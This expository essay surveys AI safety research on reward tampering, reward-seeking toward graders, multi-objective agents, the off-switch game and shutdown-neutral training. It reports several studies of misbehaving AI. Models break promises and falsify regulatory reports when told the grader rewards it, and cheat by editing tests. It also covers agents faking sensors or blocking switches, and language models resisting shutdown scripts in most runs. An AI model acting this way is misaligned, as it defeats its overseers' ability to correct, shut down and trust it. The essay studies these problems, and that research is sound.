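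A majority vote only corrects errors that depend on where the robot is. If the owner mistakenly thinks that the boiler room needs guarding, every report on it contains the same mistake. Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation for such cases, in which the agent picks at random among the options that look good enough. If 50 rooms show a reward of at least 0.8 and only one is corrupt, a random choice among them has an expected true reward of at least 0.78. The agent gives up some reward to avoid seeking out the highest reading, which may well be an error.

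### Does it help to remove the channel?

Replacing the keypad with the owner's rule does not prevent tampering if the rule scores observations, because the robot can satisfy it by faking them. One of Ring and Orseau's agents has no reward input and seeks a goal defined by its observations, and reaching that goal after n steps is worth 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose honest work takes ten steps, and the delusion box, if it exists, can show the desired observation after one. If the agent thinks the box exists with probability P, using it is worth 0.5P and honest work is worth about 0.001, so the agent prefers the box when P is above about 0.2%. An agent that uses the box also ends up worse informed than the reward maximiser, because it replaces the observations that would have told it about the world.

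Of the agents that Ring and Orseau compare, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the delusion box, because it gains nothing from observations that it has programmed itself.

Cohen argues that replacing rewards with demonstrations or comparisons doesn't remove the problem either, because an agent that learns its goal from any physical signal can still treat controlling that signal as a possible goal.

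Another approach is to compute utility from the agent's model of the world. Bill Hibbard defends such model-based utility functions in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. If the robot covers its camera with a photograph of a locked door, its observations show a locked door. But it remembers covering the camera, so its model still contains an unlocked door, and the utility stays low.

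This requires an accurate model. Hibbard replies, correctly, that an agent with an inaccurate model will have much simpler failures than wireheading, and gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. But accurate predictions aren't enough, because the designer also has to specify what counts as the door, as with Mennen's utility over programs. If the agent learns what to value from a signal, Cohen's ambiguity applies again.

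*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. It uses causal influence diagrams, which show what an agent's decisions can affect, to work out when each kind would help the agent reach its goal. A companion post, *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter), describes current-reward-function optimisation, a remedy for the first kind. The agent judges every plan by the reward function it has now, including plans that would change that function.

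For example, the guard robot's stored rule gives 1 for each good patrol, and the robot could replace it with a rule that gives 10 for any patrol. Over 100 patrols, honest work scores 100. If the robot judges plans by the rule it will have later, replacing the rule scores 1,000. If it judges them by its current rule, the new rule would leave it with no reason to check both doors, and the score could fall to 0. So it leaves the rule alone. But the current rule still reads the door sensors, and the robot can still fake those:

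| How the robot scores a plan | Gains from changing the rule? | Gains from faking its sensors? |
|---|---|---|
| Later rule, applied to later observations | Yes | Yes |
| Current rule, applied to later observations | No | Yes |
| Current rule, applied to its model of the building | No | No, if the model is right |

The robot could also have a reason to stop the owner from correcting the rule, since a correction would lower its score under the current rule.

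Everitt and colleagues conclude that a combination of design principles can remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward function or that function's inputs. Cohen objects that their solution for inputs requires a known environment, so designers would have to write a perfect model of the world by hand. He also thinks that tampering with the reward function is an imaginary problem for an agent that plans with a model. Such an agent doesn't need to represent its reward function as something that could change, so it won't plan to change it.

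### Is reward what a trained agent pursues?

All of these arguments depend on the agent choosing actions for the reward they will bring. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents that do this. The essay builds on Vladimir Mikulik's earlier *Utility ≠ Reward*, which points out that training uses reward to optimise an agent, but the agent need not be optimising for reward.

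Turner's argument applies to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. Suppose a robot has a 50% chance of picking up a piece of rubbish and otherwise drives past. Each time it picks up the rubbish and gets a reward of 1, the algorithm adjusts the robot's parameters to make that action more likely. With a suitable step size, the probability rises to 62% after one reward and 71% after two. The reward affects how much the parameters change, but the robot's policy never receives it as input. An action the robot never tries, such as pressing the reward button, is never reinforced in this way.

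In Turner's view, reward therefore strengthens whatever the agent was computing when it acted well. The robot's computations were probably about rubbish, not reward. If the robot later became clever enough to understand the button, it could foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of picking up rubbish. Since it cares about rubbish, it would decide not to press the button.

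One objection is that training selects agents for getting high reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for everything that goes with reward. For example, if the agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most of what people want is something else. The theorems that guarantee an optimal policy don't settle the question either, because they require the agent to try every action often enough. Under that assumption, anyone who learns from reward would end up traveling across the world to take cocaine.

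Turner allows for exceptions. AIXI maximises reward by definition, and if an agent already thinks about reward when it acts, reward could strengthen those thoughts. Turner also expects intelligent agents to care about reward to some degree, though not primarily.

Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without deliberately pursuing reward. For example, to do well at a series of unfamiliar video games, playing each one 50 times, an agent must use its early scores to work out what earns points and then act on the answer. A chess program can win without doing this because training has already fixed what counts as success. Cohen argues that if deliberately pursuing reward works in unfamiliar games, an agent would discover that it works elsewhere too. He also rejects the comparison with people, who have many innate desires that they didn't learn from reward.

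The video-game example shows that an agent may need to treat scores as information about its task. It is weaker evidence that the agent would prefer a high score to success at the task. Turner calls an agent with that preference a reward optimiser. A person can learn the rules of a game from the score without wanting to tamper with the scoreboard.

*Two notions of a goal*, a post on LessWrong, limits Turner's claim in another way. Learning from reward is separate from acting on what was learned only if training stops before deployment. The post contrasts this with people, who learn and act at the same time. Turner's argument also doesn't apply to agents that plan by predicting reward, because the prediction directly determines what they do.

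Even if Turner is right, errors in the reward still shape behaviour. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a small language model answers a factual question or says that it doesn't know. It gets a reward of 1 if the grader accepts its answer, 0 if the grader rejects it and 0.5 for saying that it doesn't know. Some of the graders are other language models, which make mistakes, so the study also calculates the reward that correct grading would have given. Suppose the model answers certain questions correctly 30% of the time, and the grader accepts every right answer and 40% of wrong ones. Guessing then earns an average of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58 in training, more than the 0.5 for saying that it doesn't know, although it would earn only 0.3 under correct grading. The model can learn to guess without representing the grader at all.

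### Do language models pursue the grader's approval?

Turner acknowledges not having analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has been trained on text about graders, tests and reward, so it can reason about them before reinforcement learning begins. If that reasoning leads to high scores, the process Turner describes could strengthen it.

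This is hard to detect from ordinary behaviour, because a model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues the task itself act the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguish these models by changing what a model believes the grader rewards. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, since models may disbelieve it or recognise a test, so the researchers train the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers that describe the preference as fact.

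The documents also give another party the opposite preference, because a helpful model told only that the grader likes one style of code might infer that users like it too. In one version, the grader prefers double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The other version reverses these preferences. The measure of reward-seeking is how much more often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it than when the other party does.

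Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It generally identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. They attribute this to weak training, in part because the original model already favoured the grader.

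They then applied it to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They made 36 altered copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of parties and both directions. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader rose from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. Their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the models weren't simply becoming more responsive to documents about authority.

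Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its coding task only by using it. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set reversed this. The models broke their promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
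|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any documents, so it didn't learn to break promises from them. It kept breaking promises when the documents said that doing so was rewarded, and mostly stopped when they said that honesty was rewarded. In a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the difference was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

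Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In a choice between two ways of building lists in code, learning to cheat raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5, another open model. The documents never mentioned the cheats, which suggests the models had learned something more general than how to edit test files.

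Højmark and colleagues summarise other studies with similar findings. Models from several developers have reasoned about what a grader would check or searched for the grading script. A monitor of one Anthropic model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the prompts didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In another Anthropic model, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Earlier work from 2025 found that training a model to cheat at its tasks could also make it behave badly in unrelated situations.

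This evidence counts against the strong claim that reinforcement learning won't produce agents that care about how they are scored. It also shows that leaving reward out of a model's input isn't enough to prevent a model from caring about its score, because a language model can infer from the task that its answer will be scored. But the rising trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tests were short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to refine the documents extensively before the method worked reliably, so a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

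The results don't show that these models value reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues define a model as reward-seeking if it acts on its beliefs about what the grader wants, whatever its reason. One model might have approval as its goal, while another might seek approval to avoid further changes to some other goal. Both would break the promise in this test. If no grader were watching, the first would have no approval to seek, but the second could start to pursue its other goal.

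## Are agents with richer preferences safer?

An agent that tampers with its reward only has to raise one number, and it has no other objective to weigh against doing so. Some researchers hope to make agents safer by changing the agents' preferences. An agent could have several objectives that are not combined into one, be uncertain about its objective, or have gaps in its preferences that leave it no reason to resist shutdown.

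### Several objectives instead of one

Silver and colleagues illustrate their "reward is enough" hypothesis with an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn about tides, persuade people to help or build a corporation. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out that this example closely resembles a well-known thought experiment about a superintelligent agent that enslaves humanity to make as many paperclips as possible. They want designers to give agents a vector of rewards, with explicit objectives such as safety and ethics.

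Part of the case for richer preferences is that a weighted sum of objectives can never select some balanced plans. Suppose a delivery robot serves two floors, and its owner wants both served. It has three plans, which deliver (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) parcels to the first and second floors. With a weight of w on the first floor and 1 − w on the second, the lopsided plans score 10w and 10(1 − w). At least one of these scores is 5 or more, while the balanced plan always scores 4, so no weights select it. But a scalar reward with memory of past deliveries can still select it by scoring each plan on the smaller of its two floor totals.

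Vamplew and colleagues also argue that animals have no single objective. An animal must respond to pain immediately but can respond to hunger later, and it values food more when it is hungry. This is weak evidence against scalar reward, because Singh and colleagues' simulated animal had a single reward that depended on whether it was hungry and thirsty.

Their practical argument is stronger. Suppose a robot has learned about two delivery routes:

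| Route | Deliveries | Complaints | Score if a complaint costs 0.5 | Score if a complaint costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 10 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Back streets | 7 | 1 | 6.5 | 5 |

If the owner raises the penalty for a complaint from 0.5 to 2, a robot with separate estimates of deliveries and complaints can switch to the back streets immediately, while a robot that learned only the totals 8 and 6.5 has to start learning again. Vamplew and colleagues base a cycle of review and adjustment on this ability to switch. The agent works out the best policies for many trade-offs, follows one policy, and reports which trade-off it made. After an incident, an overseer can change the trade-off, order more training or add a missing objective.

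Separate objectives could also help an agent notice when it isn't equipped to make a decision. In one example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. The control system recognises an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, so it tries to reach a responsible person or shut down safely. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has to act immediately, and people review its decision afterwards.

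An agent with richer preferences still has to make trade-offs. A robot that takes the main road makes three more deliveries and gets three more complaints, so it has treated a delivery as worth at least as much as avoiding a complaint, however it stores its estimates. If its choices between lotteries satisfy the four vNM axioms, a single utility function describes them all. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a deployed agent needs some way to make these trade-offs, and suggest a utility function as one option. Their approach adds an exchange rate that people can see and change. This is useful only while people are in control, and they concede that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for them to follow.

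### When safety always comes first

An owner who doesn't want to trade any safety for deliveries can give safety strict priority. Suppose the robot's chance of an accident today is three in a billion if it sets off now, and two in a billion if it stays in the depot and checks its brakes again. Strict priority requires the brake check, however many parcels are waiting. If the comparison is the same every day, the robot never leaves. In practice, almost any action changes some risk by one in a billion, so deliveries would hardly ever affect what the robot does.

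Paralysis would not necessarily keep the robot still. If waiting in the depot also carried a risk, it would devote all its effort to reducing that risk, perhaps by blocking the road to keep pedestrians away.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed learning algorithms for strict priorities that allow a little slack, τ. The agent estimates the value of each action separately for each objective. It discards every action whose safety value is more than τ below the best, then compares the remaining actions on the next objective in the same way. Suppose a robot has three ways to drive and τ = 0.005:

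| Action | Expected accidents | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | 0.001 | 1 |
| Drive slowly | 0.005 | 5 |
| Drive normally | 0.009 | 9 |

Driving normally is 0.008 worse than crawling, which is more than the slack allows, so the robot rules it out. It then chooses driving slowly over crawling because that is better for deliveries. With no slack, it would crawl.

Slack can make the robot less cautious when it loses an option it wasn't going to take. If crawling becomes impossible, driving normally is only 0.004 worse than the safest remaining option, so the robot switches to driving normally. Its choices between pairs of options also form a cycle: it chooses driving slowly over crawling, driving normally over driving slowly, and crawling over driving normally.

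Small allowances also add up over a run. Skalse and colleagues prove that if each choice can give up τ on the top objective, the final policy falls short of the best possible result on that objective by at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, a slack of 0.005 per choice therefore allows a shortfall of up to 0.5 discounted accidents.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that the algorithm finds the best policy under exact priorities if τ is smaller than every gap between the values of two actions. As written, this condition rules out ties, so the top objective would determine every choice and the others would never matter. The theorem is useful only if "every gap" means every nonzero gap. Even then, as they say, the condition is quite strong, because designers generally can't work out the gaps in advance.

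A second family of algorithms adjusts the policy directly. These algorithms train on the top objective first, then more slowly on the next, while keeping the top objective within a small tolerance of the level it reached. Each update uses a weighted sum of the objectives, and the weights change during training, much like the adjustable λ used to enforce a limit on an average.

Skalse and colleagues tested both families on three tasks with a cost for unsafe behaviour:

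- In a pole-balancing task with a safe region for the cart, all the lexicographic algorithms learned fairly safe policies. The value-based one earned about as much reward as ordinary algorithms that ignored the cost.
- In a large grid with unsafe squares, where one move in ten went in a random direction, the value-based algorithm was the safest of all but earned no reward. The two policy-based ones earned more reward than any of the three rival methods for constrained problems, and were about as safe as the better two.
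- At a busy road junction, every algorithm caused about as many collisions as a random driver, but the lexicographic ones still learned to reach their destination more often.

The apparent paralysis of the agent that earned nothing in the grid may have come from a failure to learn rather than from its goal, because the policy-based agents had the same priorities and did well. Skalse and colleagues say the agents at the junction failed gracefully, because they turned to the second objective when the first proved too difficult. But an owner who really put safety first would probably want the car to stay out of the junction.

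Designers can also use a fixed threshold, the approach named in the title of *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024). If any accident risk below one in a million counts as safe enough, the brake check no longer matters and the robot sets off. However, the designer has to know how safe the robot can be. If the threshold is out of reach, deliveries never count, and if it is too lenient, the robot can use up all the risk it permits. Slack doesn't require this knowledge because it is measured relative to the best available option.

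Both remedies reintroduce a crude form of the trade-off that strict priority was supposed to avoid. The agent will accept any increase in risk within the limit for one extra delivery, but no increase beyond it, however many deliveries it would gain.

### An agent that is unsure of its objective

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is meant to maximise its owner's utility but is uncertain exactly what that utility is. The robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing its off switch. It can propose the plan and wait for the owner to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which gives the owner a utility of 0.

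Suppose the plan is worth either 10 or −10 to the owner, and the robot is 60% confident that it is good. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the owner always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the owner stops the plan whenever it is bad. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone. The picture changes as the robot grows more confident or the owner makes mistakes:

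| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for an owner who never errs | Wait for an owner who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If the owner never errs, waiting for the owner is never worse than acting, but the advantage of waiting shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain. In this example, if the owner errs 10% of the time, the robot waits only when it is less than 90% confident, because the owner is then more likely to be right than it is.

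Deference depends on the owner's decision containing information. If lightning switched the robot off at random, waiting would be worth something between acting and switching off, so it could never be better than both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for the advantage of waiting when the robot's belief about the plan's value U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

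Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the owner allows a plan worth U, and its slope, π′, measures how strongly the owner's decision responds to the plan's real value. P(C) is the probability that the owner overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of those interventions being informed, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the loss if they were random. The paper's example of a case where deference would be wrong is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, because the car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

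Later work supports this view under weaker assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is boundedly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

The off-switch game is a simple case of an assistance game, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human and a robot both try to maximise the human's utility, but the robot starts out uncertain about it. The robot still maximises the expectation of one number and, like Dewey's value learners, has a fixed utility function over histories. When it is 60% confident in its plan, "asked and then allowed" is worth 10, "asked and then switched off" is worth 0, and "acted without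 asking" is worth 2. The added richness is in the robot's beliefs, which connect the owner's behaviour to the value of the plan.

Uncertainty makes the robot defer only because the owner's answer is evidence about what the plan is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent in an MDP that can't learn any more about its reward function may as well replace its uncertainty with an average. Here the average is 2, so a robot that couldn't learn from the owner would treat the plan as worth 2 and go ahead.

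The same reasoning shows how deference could fail. Suppose the robot can disable the switch and consult the owner's private notes, which reveal whether the plan is good with 95% accuracy. If the robot is 60% confident in the plan, doing this is worth 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 5.5, more than the 5 it gets by waiting for the less reliable owner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information could create this incentive. Designers also can't keep a robot deferential by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, because that makes it worse at choosing which plans to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows as the robot gets more options.

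A more basic objection is that the robot must already want to maximise its owner's utility. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) argues that giving it this goal seems to require solving the alignment problem first. If the robot instead learned to value something else, or learned the wrong rule for interpreting what its owner does, it would learn nothing it cared about when the owner pressed the switch.

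### No preference about when to stop

Elliott Thornley's proposal doesn't depend on the agent having the right goal. It starts from one of his theorems, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out in detail. Under fairly ordinary conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects if it stays on will reliably try to stop people from pressing its off switch. If it prefers what it expects after shutdown, it will press the switch itself. An agent with complete preferences avoids both only when it values the two prospects exactly equally, and any small change would make them unequal.

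Thornley therefore wants agents whose preferences have a gap there. Under his condition, "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST), the agent prefers some runs to others of the same length but has no preference between any two runs of different lengths. For example, it prefers two coins to one in a short run, and three coins to one in a long run, but has no preference between any short run and any long one. As with the egg and the album, no single utility function can represent these preferences.

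Real decisions seldom offer a choice between two certain runs. An agent usually chooses between lotteries in which shutdown might come early or late. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions lead to a rule called Neutrality+. If two lotteries give some chance to the same set of run lengths, the agent adds up its expected utility for each length, without weighting by how likely that length is, and picks the lottery with the higher sum. Suppose an agent can spend one coin's worth of effort on blocking its off switch:

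| | Leave the switch alone | Block the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 50% | 10% |
| Coins if shutdown is early | 2 | 1 |
| Coins if shutdown is late | 6 | 5 |
| Expected coins | 4 | 4.6 |
| Sum used by Neutrality+ | 8 | 6 |

An agent that maximises expected coins blocks the switch. A neutral agent leaves it alone, because blocking leaves it with one fewer coin no matter when shutdown comes, and it gives no weight to the lower chance of early shutdown. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, compare this to how a person might act if they were certain they couldn't affect their chance of dying at any moment. The sum that the neutral agent maximises is a single number, but it isn't an expected utility, because it leaves out the probabilities of the run lengths.

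The argument works only if blocking the switch lowers that option's sum. Otherwise, both sums would be 8 and the rule wouldn't favour either option.

### Training the gap with a scalar reward

To produce these preferences, Thornley and colleagues use a reward function called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent plays a series of runs in the same small grid, where it can collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. In run i, a coin of value c earns

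λ^(a − (i−1)/k) · c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length as this one, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most that the agent could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of a longer run. The factor in front reduces the reward for lengths that the agent has already chosen often.

With λ = 0.9 and two possible lengths, a perfect first run earns 1. A perfect second run earns 0.95 if it is the same length as the first and 1.05 if not. Alternating would earn the most, but the agent can't remember earlier runs or tell which run it is in. Always choosing the same length earns 1.95 over two runs, while choosing at random with even odds earns 2.00 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for this reward chooses between the lengths with equal probability and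 collects as much as possible given the length.

They measure these two behaviours as neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of run length, so with two lengths an even split scores 1 and always choosing the same one scores 0. Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available in a run of the length it chose. Their first agents, which used a simple table of states, learned to be useful and neutral without needing many more runs than agents with an ordinary reward.

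Cullen and colleagues tested whether this carries over to unfamiliar situations. They trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others, using two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C. They also fine-tuned a language model on written descriptions of grids with five courses of action to choose from:

| Agent | Usefulness on unseen tests | Neutrality on unseen tests |
|---|---|---|
| PPO network | 0.74 | 0.75 |
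| A2C network | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

A neutrality of 0.96 means choosing one of two lengths about 62% of the time and the other about 38%. The networks were 11% (PPO) and 18% (A2C) more useful than networks trained with an ordinary reward, perhaps because random choices made them less likely to overfit the training grids.

These tests show random choice between runs of known length, but the safety argument concerns agents that could pay to affect shutdown. A forum post, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extends the work to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a situation unlike their training, the models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. As *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports, DReST training changed their choices as follows:

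| Model | Average probability of paying, before | After | Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Llama | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

This is a large improvement. But a neutral agent should never pay, and Qwen still paid about three times in ten, which would be far too often for an agent that makes thousands of decisions.

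All these experiments trained the agent with an ordinary scalar reward, although no scalar utility can represent the preferences it was meant to produce. This is possible because the reward scores a whole series of runs, while the gap concerns a choice within one run. Over the series, the reward gives a complete ranking, with random choice above repetition. Because the agent can't remember earlier runs, the best policy for the series is to choose at random in each one. The forgetful guard robot had to choose its doors at random for the same reason, but here the designers want that result. So designers who want an agent to act on richer preferences don't necessarily need a richer training signal.

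It is less clear that the agents have gaps in their preferences. Thornley and colleagues define a lack of preference by behaviour, as choosing at random. Indifferent agents may also choose at random, but they should stop once one option improves. These agents continue even when the longer run offers more coins. That is evidence against indifference, but an agent that had learned that variety is rewarded would behave the same way. We can't tell from the definition whether it would remain neutral once variety was no longer rewarded, because that depends on how training generalises.

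### Is the price worth paying?

A neutral agent gives up some of what it could achieve. Safety researchers call this loss a safety tax, and Thorstad argues that it can be arbitrarily high. Suppose a short run yields 1 coin and pressing the button allows a long run that yields 100. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets 100 coins, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and gets 50.5 on average. Both have a perfect usefulness score, because the score only compares runs of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected coins would be closer to the everyday meaning of usefulness, but an agent that did well on that measure would have to prefer longer runs.

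Thornley and colleagues reply that a deployed agent wouldn't choose at random whether to keep working, because it would be choosing between lotteries, where neutrality only means never giving anything up to change the length of a run. This removes part of the problem. But if a breakdown that ends the run counts as a shutdown, a neutral robot also wouldn't spend resources on maintenance that only prevented a breakdown. The designer would have to give it a separate reason to look after itself that didn't also lead it to protect itself from its owner.

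Thorstad also doubts that agents are as hard to shut down as the proposal assumes. An urgent request to stop is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, as in the off-switch game, and an agent that cares about human wishes would take this into account. Thornley's theorem doesn't show that agents won't care about human wishes.

The experiments Thorstad reviews had mixed results. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In another study, of three leading models, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance by explaining exactly how to comply.

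Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions were a large part of the problem. That is a reasonable reading of these tests, but they involved 2025 models with little at stake. They don't establish how a more capable agent would respond if shutdown would make it lose something it valued, and the case for accepting the tax depends on that.

### Preferences or standards?

All of these proposals still describe what people want in terms of preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences don't capture the full meaning of human values, and that a utility function leaves out the possibility that those values can't be measured on a common scale. It proposes instead aligning each AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. The people the system affects would negotiate and agree on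 these standards.

A pharmacist's professional standards require refusing to sell a prescription drug to a customer without a prescription, however much the customer wants the drug or the pharmacist wants the sale. Similarly, an assistant's role could include accepting shutdown, whatever its user wants.

Standards can still conflict, as when a duty of confidentiality would prevent the system from warning someone in danger, so the system needs a way to decide between them. Developers would also have to train the system to follow the standards. If they do this by having a grader score its answers, the system is again learning from a scalar reward, and the grader's mistakes become part of what it learns.
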